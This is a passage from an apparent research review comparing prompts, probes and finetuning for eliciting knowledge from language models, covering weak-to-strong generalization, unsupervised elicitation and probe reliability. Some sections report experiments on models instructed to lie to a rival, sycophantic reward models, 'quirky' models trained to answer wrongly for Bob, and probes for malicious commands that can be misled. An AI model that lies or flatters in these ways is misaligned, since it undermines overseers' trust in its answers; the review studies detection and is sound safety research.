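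Because Burns and colleagues use the teacher's score as their floor, the share can be positive even when finetuning didn't help. On chess, some students with much weaker teachers scored lower than the same model did without finetuning, so their share would be negative with Hase's zero-shot floor.

Chess also provides a counterexample to the finding about easy data. Models finetuned on easy puzzles with correct solutions improved on the test puzzles as a whole, but on the hard puzzles they did about as well as without training, or slightly worse. The finding holds for school science but may not extend to skills like chess.

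### Weak labels for written reasoning

The results of prompting and finetuning differ more when the weak teacher supplies whole solutions instead of yes-or-no labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) gave a strong model either four of the teacher's solutions in its prompt or all of them as training data for LoRA, then measured the percentage of final answers it got right.

| Test | Strong model | Teacher | Teacher's score | Prompting | LoRA |
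|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-2-70B | Gemma-2B | 25.2 | 56.5 | 29.0 |
| OlympicArena, olympiad-level problems | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B | 11.8 | 8.6 | 12.5 |

On GSM8K, the student beat its teacher with both methods, by 31 points with prompting and 4 with LoRA. On a harder mathematics set, Llama-2-70B trained with LoRA scored below its Gemma teacher (10.0% against 11.6%). On OlympicArena, the student beat the teacher with LoRA but not with prompting. However, that test has only 313 questions, and the student trained with LoRA answered just two more correctly than the teacher and 12 more than the prompted student.

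The GSM8K comparison isn't matched, because LoRA trained on 7,000 solutions while the prompt contained only four. A model can learn a teacher's typical mistakes from thousands of wrong solutions, but hardly from four. To reduce this problem, Yang and colleagues kept only the questions on which the teacher and the prompted student reached the same answer. They finetuned several models on these solutions, some of them written by the student, and the best model scored 60.1%. The low LoRA score therefore seems to come mostly from the wrong solutions, not from a general weakness of finetuning.

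Burns and colleagues had already found that results depend on how easily a student can copy its teacher's errors. They added the weak label to each question in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" This in effect gave the student a misleading feature that fits the training labels perfectly. The average share on language tasks fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

### The selection hypothesis

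Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out what a model learned in pretraining and don't teach it new skills. Burns and colleagues hoped weak labels would do the same. According to this selection hypothesis, a little further training only picks out the relevant part of what the model already knows. Something like this must be true of the prompting results, because a model can't learn college chemistry from ten third-grade questions.

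The hypothesis would also explain why the methods give similar results here but different results for invented facts. A prompt, a probe and a small change to the weights can all select knowledge that the model already has. Researchers first have to add an invented fact to the prompt or the weights, and how they add it affects what the model can do with it.

If the hypothesis is right, weak labels shouldn't help a model that has barely begun pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested this on 471 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). They froze each checkpoint and trained a linear layer on it to judge chatbot answers, using labels from a teacher model with about a billion parameters. Students built on the earliest checkpoints did not beat the teacher, but later ones did, and the gains eventually levelled off.

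A checkpoint's success also correlated with how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from its activations (R² of about 0.90 in one setting). The student was itself a linear readout of the same activations, so this correlation is weaker support than it appears.

Another way to test the hypothesis is to limit what training can change. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's activations. Because the vectors are the same for every question, only the frozen model can distinguish one question from another. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as with LoRA (74.5%), which trains far more parameters. The timing also fits the hypothesis. In OLMo-2-7B, the vectors helped with text classification after 9 billion tokens of pretraining,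 but with science questions only after about 105 billion.

In the same study, the vectors also learned an arbitrary cipher and an arbitrary lookup table as well as LoRA did, so they can store new information. Success with a fixed vector therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge unless the test questions go beyond the training items. Examples in a prompt changed the activations in ways that depended more on the question than LoRA's changes did, and the average change was nearly perpendicular to LoRA's. Prompting and LoRA can apparently use the same knowledge and reach similar scores while working differently inside the model.

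*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) also proves that selection can work in principle, using a two-layer network. The network has to find one direction among d dimensions, and the proof assumes that pretraining has narrowed the search to s of them. Learning the direction from a weak teacher then takes on the order of s^(3/2) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, however large d is. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is roughly 1,000 examples, while a learner without pretraining needs on the order of 10,000 or more. Because the proof assumes the narrowing, it can't show that real models work this way.

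### Rival explanations

If a model saw the test questions and their answers in pretraining, a few examples of any difficulty might be enough to make it recall them, which would be a trivial kind of selection. Hase's team couldn't rule this out, and they say that one of their other models, Qwen-72B, seems to have been trained on StrategyQA.

An image experiment by Burns and colleagues largely avoids the problem of leaked answers. The student was a network pretrained on images without any labels, and the teacher was AlexNet, an older classifier that got 56.6% of the test images right. A linear probe on the student scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. The student thus recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore doesn't require leaked answers, though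 leaks may still inflate the results on language tasks.

Another possibility is that the examples teach a model only the format of the answers. To test this, Hase's team wrote prompts with trivial questions in the right format, such as which of four foods is usually yellow. Accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, and the best prompt was significantly better than the others in three of four comparisons. If only the format mattered, every prompt should have worked equally well, so this is good evidence against the format explanation for MMLU and StrategyQA. But it fits poorly with the team's view that the difficulty of the examples hardly matters.

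Format probably explains much more on GSM8K. Eight examples raised accuracy from 4.8% to 56.2%. Eight word problems can't teach a model that much arithmetic, but they can show it how to write out a solution and where to put the answer. Easy problems do this about as well as hard ones.

Finally, the methods may agree because they all reach the same limit. On ARC, the untrained model scored 85.9% and the best method 91.8%, which leaves little room for a difference between easy and hard examples, or between prompts and probes. This matters because only ARC gave precise shares. The objection applies less to the weak-to-strong experiments, since many of them paired a strong student with a far weaker teacher.

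### Newer models and finer grades of difficulty

The main evidence against easy-to-hard generalization comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty, both estimated from the results. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty. The team sorted each of six question sets into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then fully finetuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

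Training helped most on question groups close in difficulty to the training data. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below the zero-shot score. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group did well on groups of similar difficulty but much worse on the harder half.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated the transfer from easy to hard questions. They attribute the difference partly to their measure of difficulty, which has little to do with what people find hard. On ARC and MMLU-Pro, for example, it correlates weakly or not at all with school grade. But Hase and colleagues also used one measure based on models' performance, and training on easy data still worked well by that measure. Kordi and colleagues' use of ten difficulty groups explains the difference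 better, because it allows wider gaps in difficulty between training and test questions, and Hase and colleagues' results got worse as that gap widened.

Some of Kordi's results don't contradict the earlier ones. On ARC, training on any group changed accuracy very little. If hard examples don't help either, there is no gap for easy examples to recover. The newer models had already been trained to follow instructions, so they probably had less to gain from seeing the format.

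The amount of training also differs. Hase's QLoRA runs usually made 12 updates to the weights, while five passes over one MMLU-Pro group make about 750. A few updates may select knowledge the model already has, while hundreds may start to fit the model to the kind of question in the training data. Kordi's team used only full finetuning, with one learning rate, so their experiments can't show whether a prompt or a probe would have failed at the same distance between training and test questions.

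Other recent studies suggest that the training objective matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every training method except plain supervised finetuning improved the results, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. *MetaLint* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to find violations of easily detected coding rules and tested it on harder ones. Supervised finetuning mainly taught the model the output format, and further training on pairs of better and worse answers helped it transfer to the harder rules. The wording of the task also mattered. When the team replaced the description of each rule with a general request to find problems, the model scored zero on the hard rules, even though it trained on the same 50,000 examples.

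These two studies compare ways of training a model's weights, so we can learn little from them about prompts or probes. But in both, as in the work of Kordi's and Yang's teams, plain supervised finetuning was the method that failed to generalize to hard questions or to improve much on a weak teacher. A negative result from that method alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn from easy or weakly labelled data.

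## Training data that fit more than one rule

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognize true statements, and a character called Alice endorses exactly the true statements in the training data. "True" and "endorsed by Alice" then fit the labels equally well. A probe, a prompted model or a finetuned model could learn either rule, and test data of the same kind won't reveal which. If every method learns "endorsed by Alice", their results will agree even though none of them has learned to recognize truth. Similar results from prompts, probes and LoRA, such as those on easy and hard questions, are therefore reassuring only if the test includes cases where the rules give different answers.

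Even two runs of one method can differ in this way. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for two labels that agree on every training example. In one experiment, the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit and instructed it to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit is therefore also the instructed answer. Two probes, trained on ally trials with differently worded instructions, both classified new ally trials perfectly. On the same set of rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. AUROC, or AUC, is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The second probe ranked the rival trials almost exactly backwards, as a probe for the instructed answer would.

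### Reward models and the GENIES tests

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, looked for such hidden rules in reward models, which here had to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction. The study, known as GENIES, covers 69 shifts between training and test data. The team mostly used LLaMA-30B, trained with LoRA and a new random output layer. They measured

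elicitation = accuracy on the shifted test / accuracy after training on that kind of data

Large changes in topic and difficulty did little harm to elicitation. Training on Python problems gave 87% elicitation on US history questions and 96% on problems in an altered version of Python. Training on easy pattern puzzles gave 75% on much harder ones. Guessing gives about 50% when the ceiling is near 100%, so these figures are less impressive than they look.

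The team also wrote tests in which following the instruction conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the prompt offers the responder $100 to disobey. The table shows some of the accuracy percentages for models trained on a single subject.

| Training data | Test | Zero-shot | LoRA | Trained on the test's kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | rewards for disobeying | 48.3 | 45.6 | 91.9 |
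| Python | common misconceptions | 40.7 | 58.8 | 93.9 |
| Python | requests for a wrong answer | 18.4 | 42.4 | 95.2 |
| Pattern puzzles | reasoning questions that invite a typical human mistake | 36.8 | 13.2 | 100.0 |
| Pattern puzzles | sycophancy (going along with the user's opinion) | 51.6 | 94.4 | 96.8 |

The last column shows that the model could distinguish good responses from bad ones. In the first four rows, LoRA training had apparently taught it a different rule that happened to work on the training subject.

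One candidate rule is to choose the response to which the language model assigns the higher probability, as the zero-shot model does. Across all the tests, the LoRA-trained model agreed with the zero-shot model on 70% of examples but was right on only 66%. Still, Clymer's team doubt that training taught this rule directly, because how well the rule worked on the training data only weakly predicted how much the two models' mistakes overlapped (r = 0.2). They suggest that models more easily learn features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, but they have only weak evidence for this.

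### Whether another method finds the right rule

Clymer and colleagues chose 15 difficult shifts and compared seven methods on them. The best method was a linear probe whose direction is the difference between the average activations for good responses and for bad ones. The gain in the next table is (score − zero-shot score) / ceiling. Its maximum is roughly 48%, not 100%, because the formula divides by the ceiling instead of the gap between the ceiling and the zero-shot score.

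| Method | Accuracy in distribution | Gain on the 15 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-averages probe on attention outputs | 86% | 12% |
| Similar probe on whole-layer activations | 84% | 9% |
| LoRA | 94% | 4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 61% | 1% |
| Prompt tuning | 84% | −1% |
| Guessing | 50% | −1% |

Two of the 15 shifts account for almost all of the probe's lead over LoRA. In one of them, the better response is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. LoRA gained nothing on this shift and the probe gained 63%. But the zero-shot model was nearly always wrong, so guessing would have gained 52%. The probe must have answered only about 60% correctly, which suggests it had mostly stopped following the wrong rule without learning the right one.

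The other shift is from training on ordinary instructions to testing for sycophancy. Scores calculated from the published gains are about 42% for LoRA, 74% for the best probe and 91% for the probe on whole-layer activations. With the same model and training data, one method thus seems to produce a sycophantic judge and another a fairly reliable one.

No method did consistently better than the others, and even the best was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. The team picked these shifts partly because LoRA did poorly on them, which puts LoRA at a disadvantage in this comparison. On the larger set of shifts in topic, difficulty and format, LoRA and the best probe both gained 7%.

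The methods mostly did poorly on the same shifts. Their accuracies were correlated across the 15 shifts, and their gains were correlated even more strongly. Clymer's team infer from this that the methods use similar representations. The correlation in accuracy is decent evidence for that. The correlation in gains is weaker evidence, because each method's gain on a shift is its accuracy minus the same zero-shot score. This can make gains correlate even between methods that have nothing else in common. For example, even guessing shows a large gain where the zero-shot score is very low.

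Some wrong rules were more persistent than others. On most of the shifts tested, drawing just 6 of the 650 training examples from the same kind of data as the test completely changed the outcome. But the preference for short responses persisted even when 10% of the training examples contradicted it.

### Looking for knowledge without labels

Labels can fit several rules, but a method without labels has even less to choose between them. Unsupervised elicitation tries to get accurate answers from a model without any correct labels, for use on questions that people can't answer reliably. The best-known version is contrast-consistent search, from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It completes each question with "Yes" and then with "No", and stores the activations for both. After subtracting the average activation for each word, it trains a linear probe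 to turn the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. For each question, the probe minimizes

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rewards confidence, since it is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy this loss perfectly. For example, a probe could follow the rule "Alice endorses it", giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the rule gives "yes", and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 otherwise. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, just as they would be for a perfect truth probe. The proof shows that the loss doesn't favor the truth over other such rules, but not that a linear probe can express every rule or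 that training will find it.

In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the methods found the feature most prominent in the activations. With ordinary film reviews, they separated positive reviews from negative ones quite accurately. The team then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review at random, and told the model that Alice was an expert. Contrast-consistent search now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. So did two simpler methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which activations vary most. Ending the prompts with "Banana" or "Shed" at random had a similar effect, although some runs of contrast-consistent search found neither the random word nor the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes in the Alice experiment may detect only whether the word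 "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matches the one in the answer, rather than represent an opinion.

Separate evidence suggests that models can represent truth and endorsement differently. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for whether people of a past era believed a falsehood was nearly perpendicular to a truth probe. A model may therefore contain both directions, and a method can reliably pick the right one only if the training data distinguish between them.

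Unsupervised elicitation can work well when the wanted concept is the prominent one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a few random labels and repeatedly relabel examples so that the model can predict each label from the others. They also correct contradictions, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem both marked "true". Finetuning Llama 3 models on these labels gave 77.0% accuracy at checking arithmetic solutions and 90.9% on common misconceptions, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% with correct labels. Contrast-consistent search scored 67% and 63%. But when the hidden aim was to prefer poems that mention the sun, the new method did no better than guessing. Nothing in the task description indicated this preference, so the most predictable labels reflected some other idea of a good poem.

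### Misleading features in more realistic data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets make unsupervised elicitation methods look better than they are. In those sets, truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets without these advantages and compared prompts with probes on pretrained Llama 3.1 models.

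The prompts were zero-shot, few-shot with random or correct labels, and bootstrapped. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, and those labels go into the prompt for the next round. The probes included contrast-consistent search, PCA, a supervised probe, a probe trained on easy labelled statements comparing the size of two numbers, and ensembles of many probes. Methods that used the correct labels for the task served only as upper bounds on performance.

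In the first dataset, the model had to pick the correct solution to an arithmetic problem from two options. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one answer, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

Two datasets contained misleading features naturally. In a collection of political statements, political leaning was unrelated to factual accuracy. When used to judge accuracy, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information to judge many of the statements, but that alone would produce random answers and wouldn't explain the match with political leaning. In a collection of online comments, the methods were used to find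 sexually explicit ones. All except bootstrapped prompting, including the ensembles of PCA probes, gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

Canavan's team explains these results by salience, meaning how prominent a feature is to the model. This explanation fits the experiments with Alice, but the team infers the salience of political leaning from the same errors that salience is supposed to explain. Measuring in advance how much each feature contributes to the activations would be a better test.

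### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

Someone looking for rare misbehaviour will have mostly harmless examples to train on. If every training claim is correct, "Yes" is always the true completion and "No" the false one. Subtracting the average for each word, as contrast-consistent search does, should then also remove information about truth. Both contrast-consistent search and PCA performed worse when all the arithmetic solutions were correct. They performed no worse than usual when all the solutions were wrong, although the same argument applies.

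The team's most realistic test was ranking sequences of computer commands by whether they were malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on easy number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it wasn't trained on the command data. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, for which contrast-consistent search could reach 0.75 on balanced data. In a summary of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the weak results on balanced data partly to prominent features such as length.

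The score of 0.87 warrants some caution because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A classifier that detected only whether the weaker model had written a command would have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79.

The easy training data also fit two rules. A statement of the form "x is larger than y" is true exactly when the first number is larger, so a probe could learn to compare the numbers and ignore the claim. That rule is always wrong on "smaller than" statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) cites accuracies for probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones: 7% on Llama-2-13B and 55% on Llama-2-70B. The smaller model's probe had almost certainly learned something other than truth, while the larger model's was near chance. These results come from older models and a different kind of probe,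 so they can't explain the results on commands, but they show that a simple training set can easily fail to determine which rule a probe learns.

Finally, Canavan's team mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores. Some methods ranked the arithmetic solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all the methods without access to the task's labels were about as confident on the opinions as on the arithmetic. They failed the test by following different rules. Contrast-consistent search largely separated mathematics from politics, while bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal answers correct.

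Two choices in the set-up favoured particular methods. The team read all probes from the layer where contrast-consistent search did best on the original arithmetic data, and they used the correct test labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". They didn't test finetuning, so the study can't show whether LoRA or full finetuning has the weaknesses that prompts and probes share. The GENIES tests extend the evidence to LoRA, but they used an older model and different tasks.

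### What agreement between methods can establish

Agreement between methods would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. Suppose that under each of three methods, the model has a 30% chance of learning the wrong rule. If those chances are independent, all three methods give the wrong result only 2.7% of the time. If all three rely on whichever feature is most prominent in the same pretrained model, they are all wrong 30% of the time, and the second and third methods add no evidence.

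Real methods lie between these extremes. Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, even though PCA ignores the consistency condition. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of yes-or-no questions. Agreement above that level could mean that the methods share a wrong rule, or that some questions are harder for every method. The sycophancy result in GENIES shows that methods can also diverge completely.

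Agreement between methods can still rule out causes specific to one method. If a prompt and a probe both follow political leaning, a badly trained output layer or distorted features can't be the whole explanation, because neither method changes the model's weights. The cause more likely lies in the model and the data. But agreement can't show that the shared rule is the intended one unless the test includes cases where the plausible rules give different answers. A good test with such cases is more informative than another method that passes the old test.

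Researchers can also choose training data that separates the rules. When Jayabahu trained probes on both ally and rival trials, the probes ranked new rival trials perfectly in all ten main set-ups, though they had about twice as many training examples. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances its labels so that features of the answer alone carry no information about correctness. It also lists rival rules that came up in earlier studies of truth probes, including answer length and cues in the question. However, researchers have to think of a rival rule before they can balance the data against it, and unsupervised methods are meant for questions where people can't check the answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that in such cases a wrong rule may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

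## What a model knows, as measured by probes, probabilities and prompts

Researchers can test the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions about what it knows. Asking a small model which of two sentences is better makes its knowledge of grammar look worse than comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. For some larger models, asking now works better. Probes can recover correct answers that a model doesn't give. But a probe reads activations that depend on the prompt, so probes and prompts aren't independent measurements.

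### Sentence probabilities and questions about grammar

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. To test a model's grammar, a researcher can compare two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and count the model as correct if the first is more probable. The researcher can instead ask the model which of the two sentences is better (a forced-choice prompt) or whether a single sentence is acceptable (a yes/no prompt).

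*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared probabilities with prompts on six models, from a Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters to GPT-3.5. Probabilities generally did as well as prompts or better. The two methods agreed less the further the question was from next-word prediction.

A prompt tests both whether a model can distinguish the sentences and whether it can report the result. Suppose a model gives the correct sentence a higher probability in 90% of pairs but, when asked to choose, picks the more probable sentence only 60% of the time. It will then answer correctly in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases, and a researcher who used only the prompt would think it had learned almost nothing. Hu and Levy therefore warn against treating failure on such prompts as conclusive evidence that a model lacks specific linguistic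 knowledge. They had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because the provider didn't release token probabilities, so they couldn't test whether the gap would close in stronger models.

### Where forced choice overtakes probabilities

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 newer models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. The subject was focus-sensitivity, which means that the truth or suitability of a sentence can depend on which word the speaker stresses. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the first of these answers is fine and the second is odd:

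- Phil gave a book to the SENATOR.
- Phil gave a BOOK to the senator.

Either sentence would be acceptable after some other question, so the model has to use the context. In the probability test, it is correct if

log P(first answer | question) > log P(second answer | question)

In the forced-choice test, the model is prompted to choose the better of two sentences, labeled A and B. Pasternak ran each pair in both orders and added the log probabilities of the two correct replies, then did the same for the two wrong ones. Suppose a model answers "A" with probability 0.9 when A is the good sentence, but with probability 0.6 when B is the good one. The correct replies have a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the wrong ones 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the model gets credit for the pair even though it favors "A".

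The dataset had 282 pairs, each with eight styles of emphasis such as capitals, bold and italics. Sentence probabilities scored above chance for every model, and in the smaller models they did better than both forced-choice and yes/no prompts, as Hu and Levy would have expected. In the larger Gemma 4 models, however, forced choice did much better than sentence probabilities. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% with one wording of the forced-choice prompt and 91.7% with another. At 12 billion parameters, only one of the two wordings did significantly better than sentence probabilities. Yes/no prompts generally did worse than forced choice.

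Pasternak's explanation is that these models rarely emphasize a word unless emphasis appears earlier in the conversation. This makes sentences with emphasis improbable and their probabilities less informative, whereas a forced-choice prompt already contains the emphasis. The explanation works only if emphasis lowers the probability of one sentence in a pair more than the other, since both have an emphasized word and equal reductions would cancel out. The reductions are probably unequal, because a model may be far less likely to write "BOOK" than "SENATOR" for reasons unrelated to the question, and that difference can hide the effect of the context.

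A second experiment supports the explanation. Pasternak replaced the usual emphasis with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to write unprompted. Probabilities stayed above chance for all 17 models, so what the models have learned isn't tied to familiar kinds of emphasis. But accuracy fell more for probabilities than for forced choice. Forced choice significantly beat probabilities in 12 of 34 cases (two wordings for each of 17 models), up from 5 with the usual emphasis. Yes/no prompts were close to chance, so a researcher who used only those would have missed the knowledge.

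This result covers only one linguistic phenomenon and may not extend to ordinary grammar, where the test sentences look like normal text. Pasternak also doubts that the two methods measure the same thing. Probabilities may test how a model produces a sentence, while prompts may test how it interprets one. If so, neither score is a flawed version of the other, and a model could be better at producing sentences than at interpreting them, or the reverse.

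### A probe for grammar

Probes are a third way to measure what the same model knows. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a damaged copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it on sentences that linguists had written or labelled.

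The probe beat sentence probabilities on all three English grammar benchmarks, but probabilities did better on pairs of grammatical sentences in which one was less plausible than the other. So neither method is the better measure of linguistic knowledge in general. The probe seems to respond mainly to form, while probabilities also depend on meaning and word frequency.

The English-trained probe also worked in other languages. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. AUC compares every acceptable sentence with every unacceptable one, while accuracy compares only the two sentences in each pair.

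| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish, AUC | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Russian, AUC | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Dutch, AUC | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Dutch, accuracy on pairs | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Chinese, accuracy on pairs | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The two Dutch rows use the same sentences and the same model, but the better method changes with the scoring rule. This happened with all four models in the multilingual tests. The sentences in a pair share most of their words, so differences in topic and word frequency largely cancel out. AUC also compares unrelated sentences, where these differences can outweigh a grammatical error.

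*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) argues that researchers must show that a probe like this detects more than differences in sentence probability. Wang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the probe's scores and sentence probabilities, which is some evidence that it does.

### Analogies

The largest reported gap between a probe and a prompt is in *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026). Models ranked a set of candidates by how closely each paralleled a given passage. In the rhetorical task, the passages came from 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, and parallel passages share a pattern of wording or a reversal of meaning ("health might be wounded, life might die"). In the narrative task, two stories are parallel if they illustrate the same proverb, even when their characters and settings differ.

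The score is mean average precision, or MAP. For one passage, the experimenter goes down the ranked list and, at each correct candidate, records what share of the candidates so far are correct. If the correct ones are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and their average is 0.75. MAP is the mean of these averages over all passages, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model and method | Rhetorical | Narrative |
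|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, trained probe | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama 1B, similarity of activations, no training | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Llama 1B, prompted | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Distance between the passages alone | 0.98 | – |

The best probe was a small neural network, but a linear one scored nearly as well (0.91 on the rhetorical task). McGovern and colleagues conclude that the Llama models encode rhetorical structure but can't use it when following an instruction. The closed models' high scores show that a prompt can work for this task. On narratives, McGovern and colleagues take the equal scores to mean that the information is both weakly encoded and hard to access. They recommend using probes and prompts together.

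The last row of the table undermines the rhetorical comparison because it shows that ranking passages by distance alone beats every model. Parallel passages usually stand close together in a sermon. The team computed activations from whole sermons, which can carry information about position, but shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove that cue. The probe may therefore have succeeded largely by finding nearby passages, which the prompted model could not do. A matched comparison would give positional information to both methods or to neither.

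The prompted Llama models also seem to have been guessing. With one correct candidate among 20, a random order gives an average precision of about 0.18, almost exactly their score. On narratives, they ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one 45% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The matching scores of 0.35 therefore don't show that the two methods found the same limited knowledge. The prompt also asked for 20 numerical scores and written reasons in a fixed format, which is a demanding task for a model with a billion parameters. A forced choice between two passages might have revealed more knowledge.

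### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

In both of these comparisons, a prompted model might fail because the task is awkward. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) instead trained models that can give the right answer but in some contexts don't. They finetuned eight models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The training answers were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, but contained a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

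They then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts only and tested them on Bob's. They measured how much of the gap in AUROC each probe recovered between a floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. It runs the model once with each possible answer and gives the probe both sets of activations. In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

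When Alice's and Bob's answers differ, the probe and the model's output therefore tend to give opposite answers. A prompt could still elicit the correct answer, though, if "Bob" were replaced with "Alice". The finetuning also encouraged the model to keep representing the truth, because it had to answer correctly for Alice. A model that never had to answer truthfully might not keep a representation that is so easy for a probe to read.

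In Alice's contexts, the true answer is also the one the model is about to give, so probes trained on them could learn to track either. What they learned depended partly on the layer. Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's errors. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe reached at least 95% of the best above-chance performance on familiar data. Someone who probed only the final layer could have concluded that the models had lost the correct answers.

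The results also depended on how the team finetuned the models. They used LoRA for the main results, then repeated the harder test with full finetuning on all but the largest model. The table shows the percentage of the gap recovered.

| Probe | Models made with LoRA | Models made with full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 76 | 69 |
| Logistic regression | 68 | 63 |
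| Difference of averages | 68 | 57 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 53 | 58 |
| Average of all methods tested | 56 | 53 |

The floors and ceilings were nearly the same for both kinds of model, so the percentages are comparable. Probes recover much of the gap in both, but a conclusion about which probe to use doesn't carry over from one kind to the other. Difference of averages beat contrast-consistent search, the method that trains without labels, by 15 points on the LoRA models and trailed it by 1 point on the others. Mallen and colleagues suggest that LoRA may help by acting as regularization. Perhaps a low-rank correction preserves more of the original representation of truth, but the experiment doesn't test that.

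### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe's accuracy may come partly from its own training instead of the model, which is why researchers sometimes retrain it on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed this check and called it a control task. For parts of speech, an experimenter gives each distinct word a random tag and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. The result is

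selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

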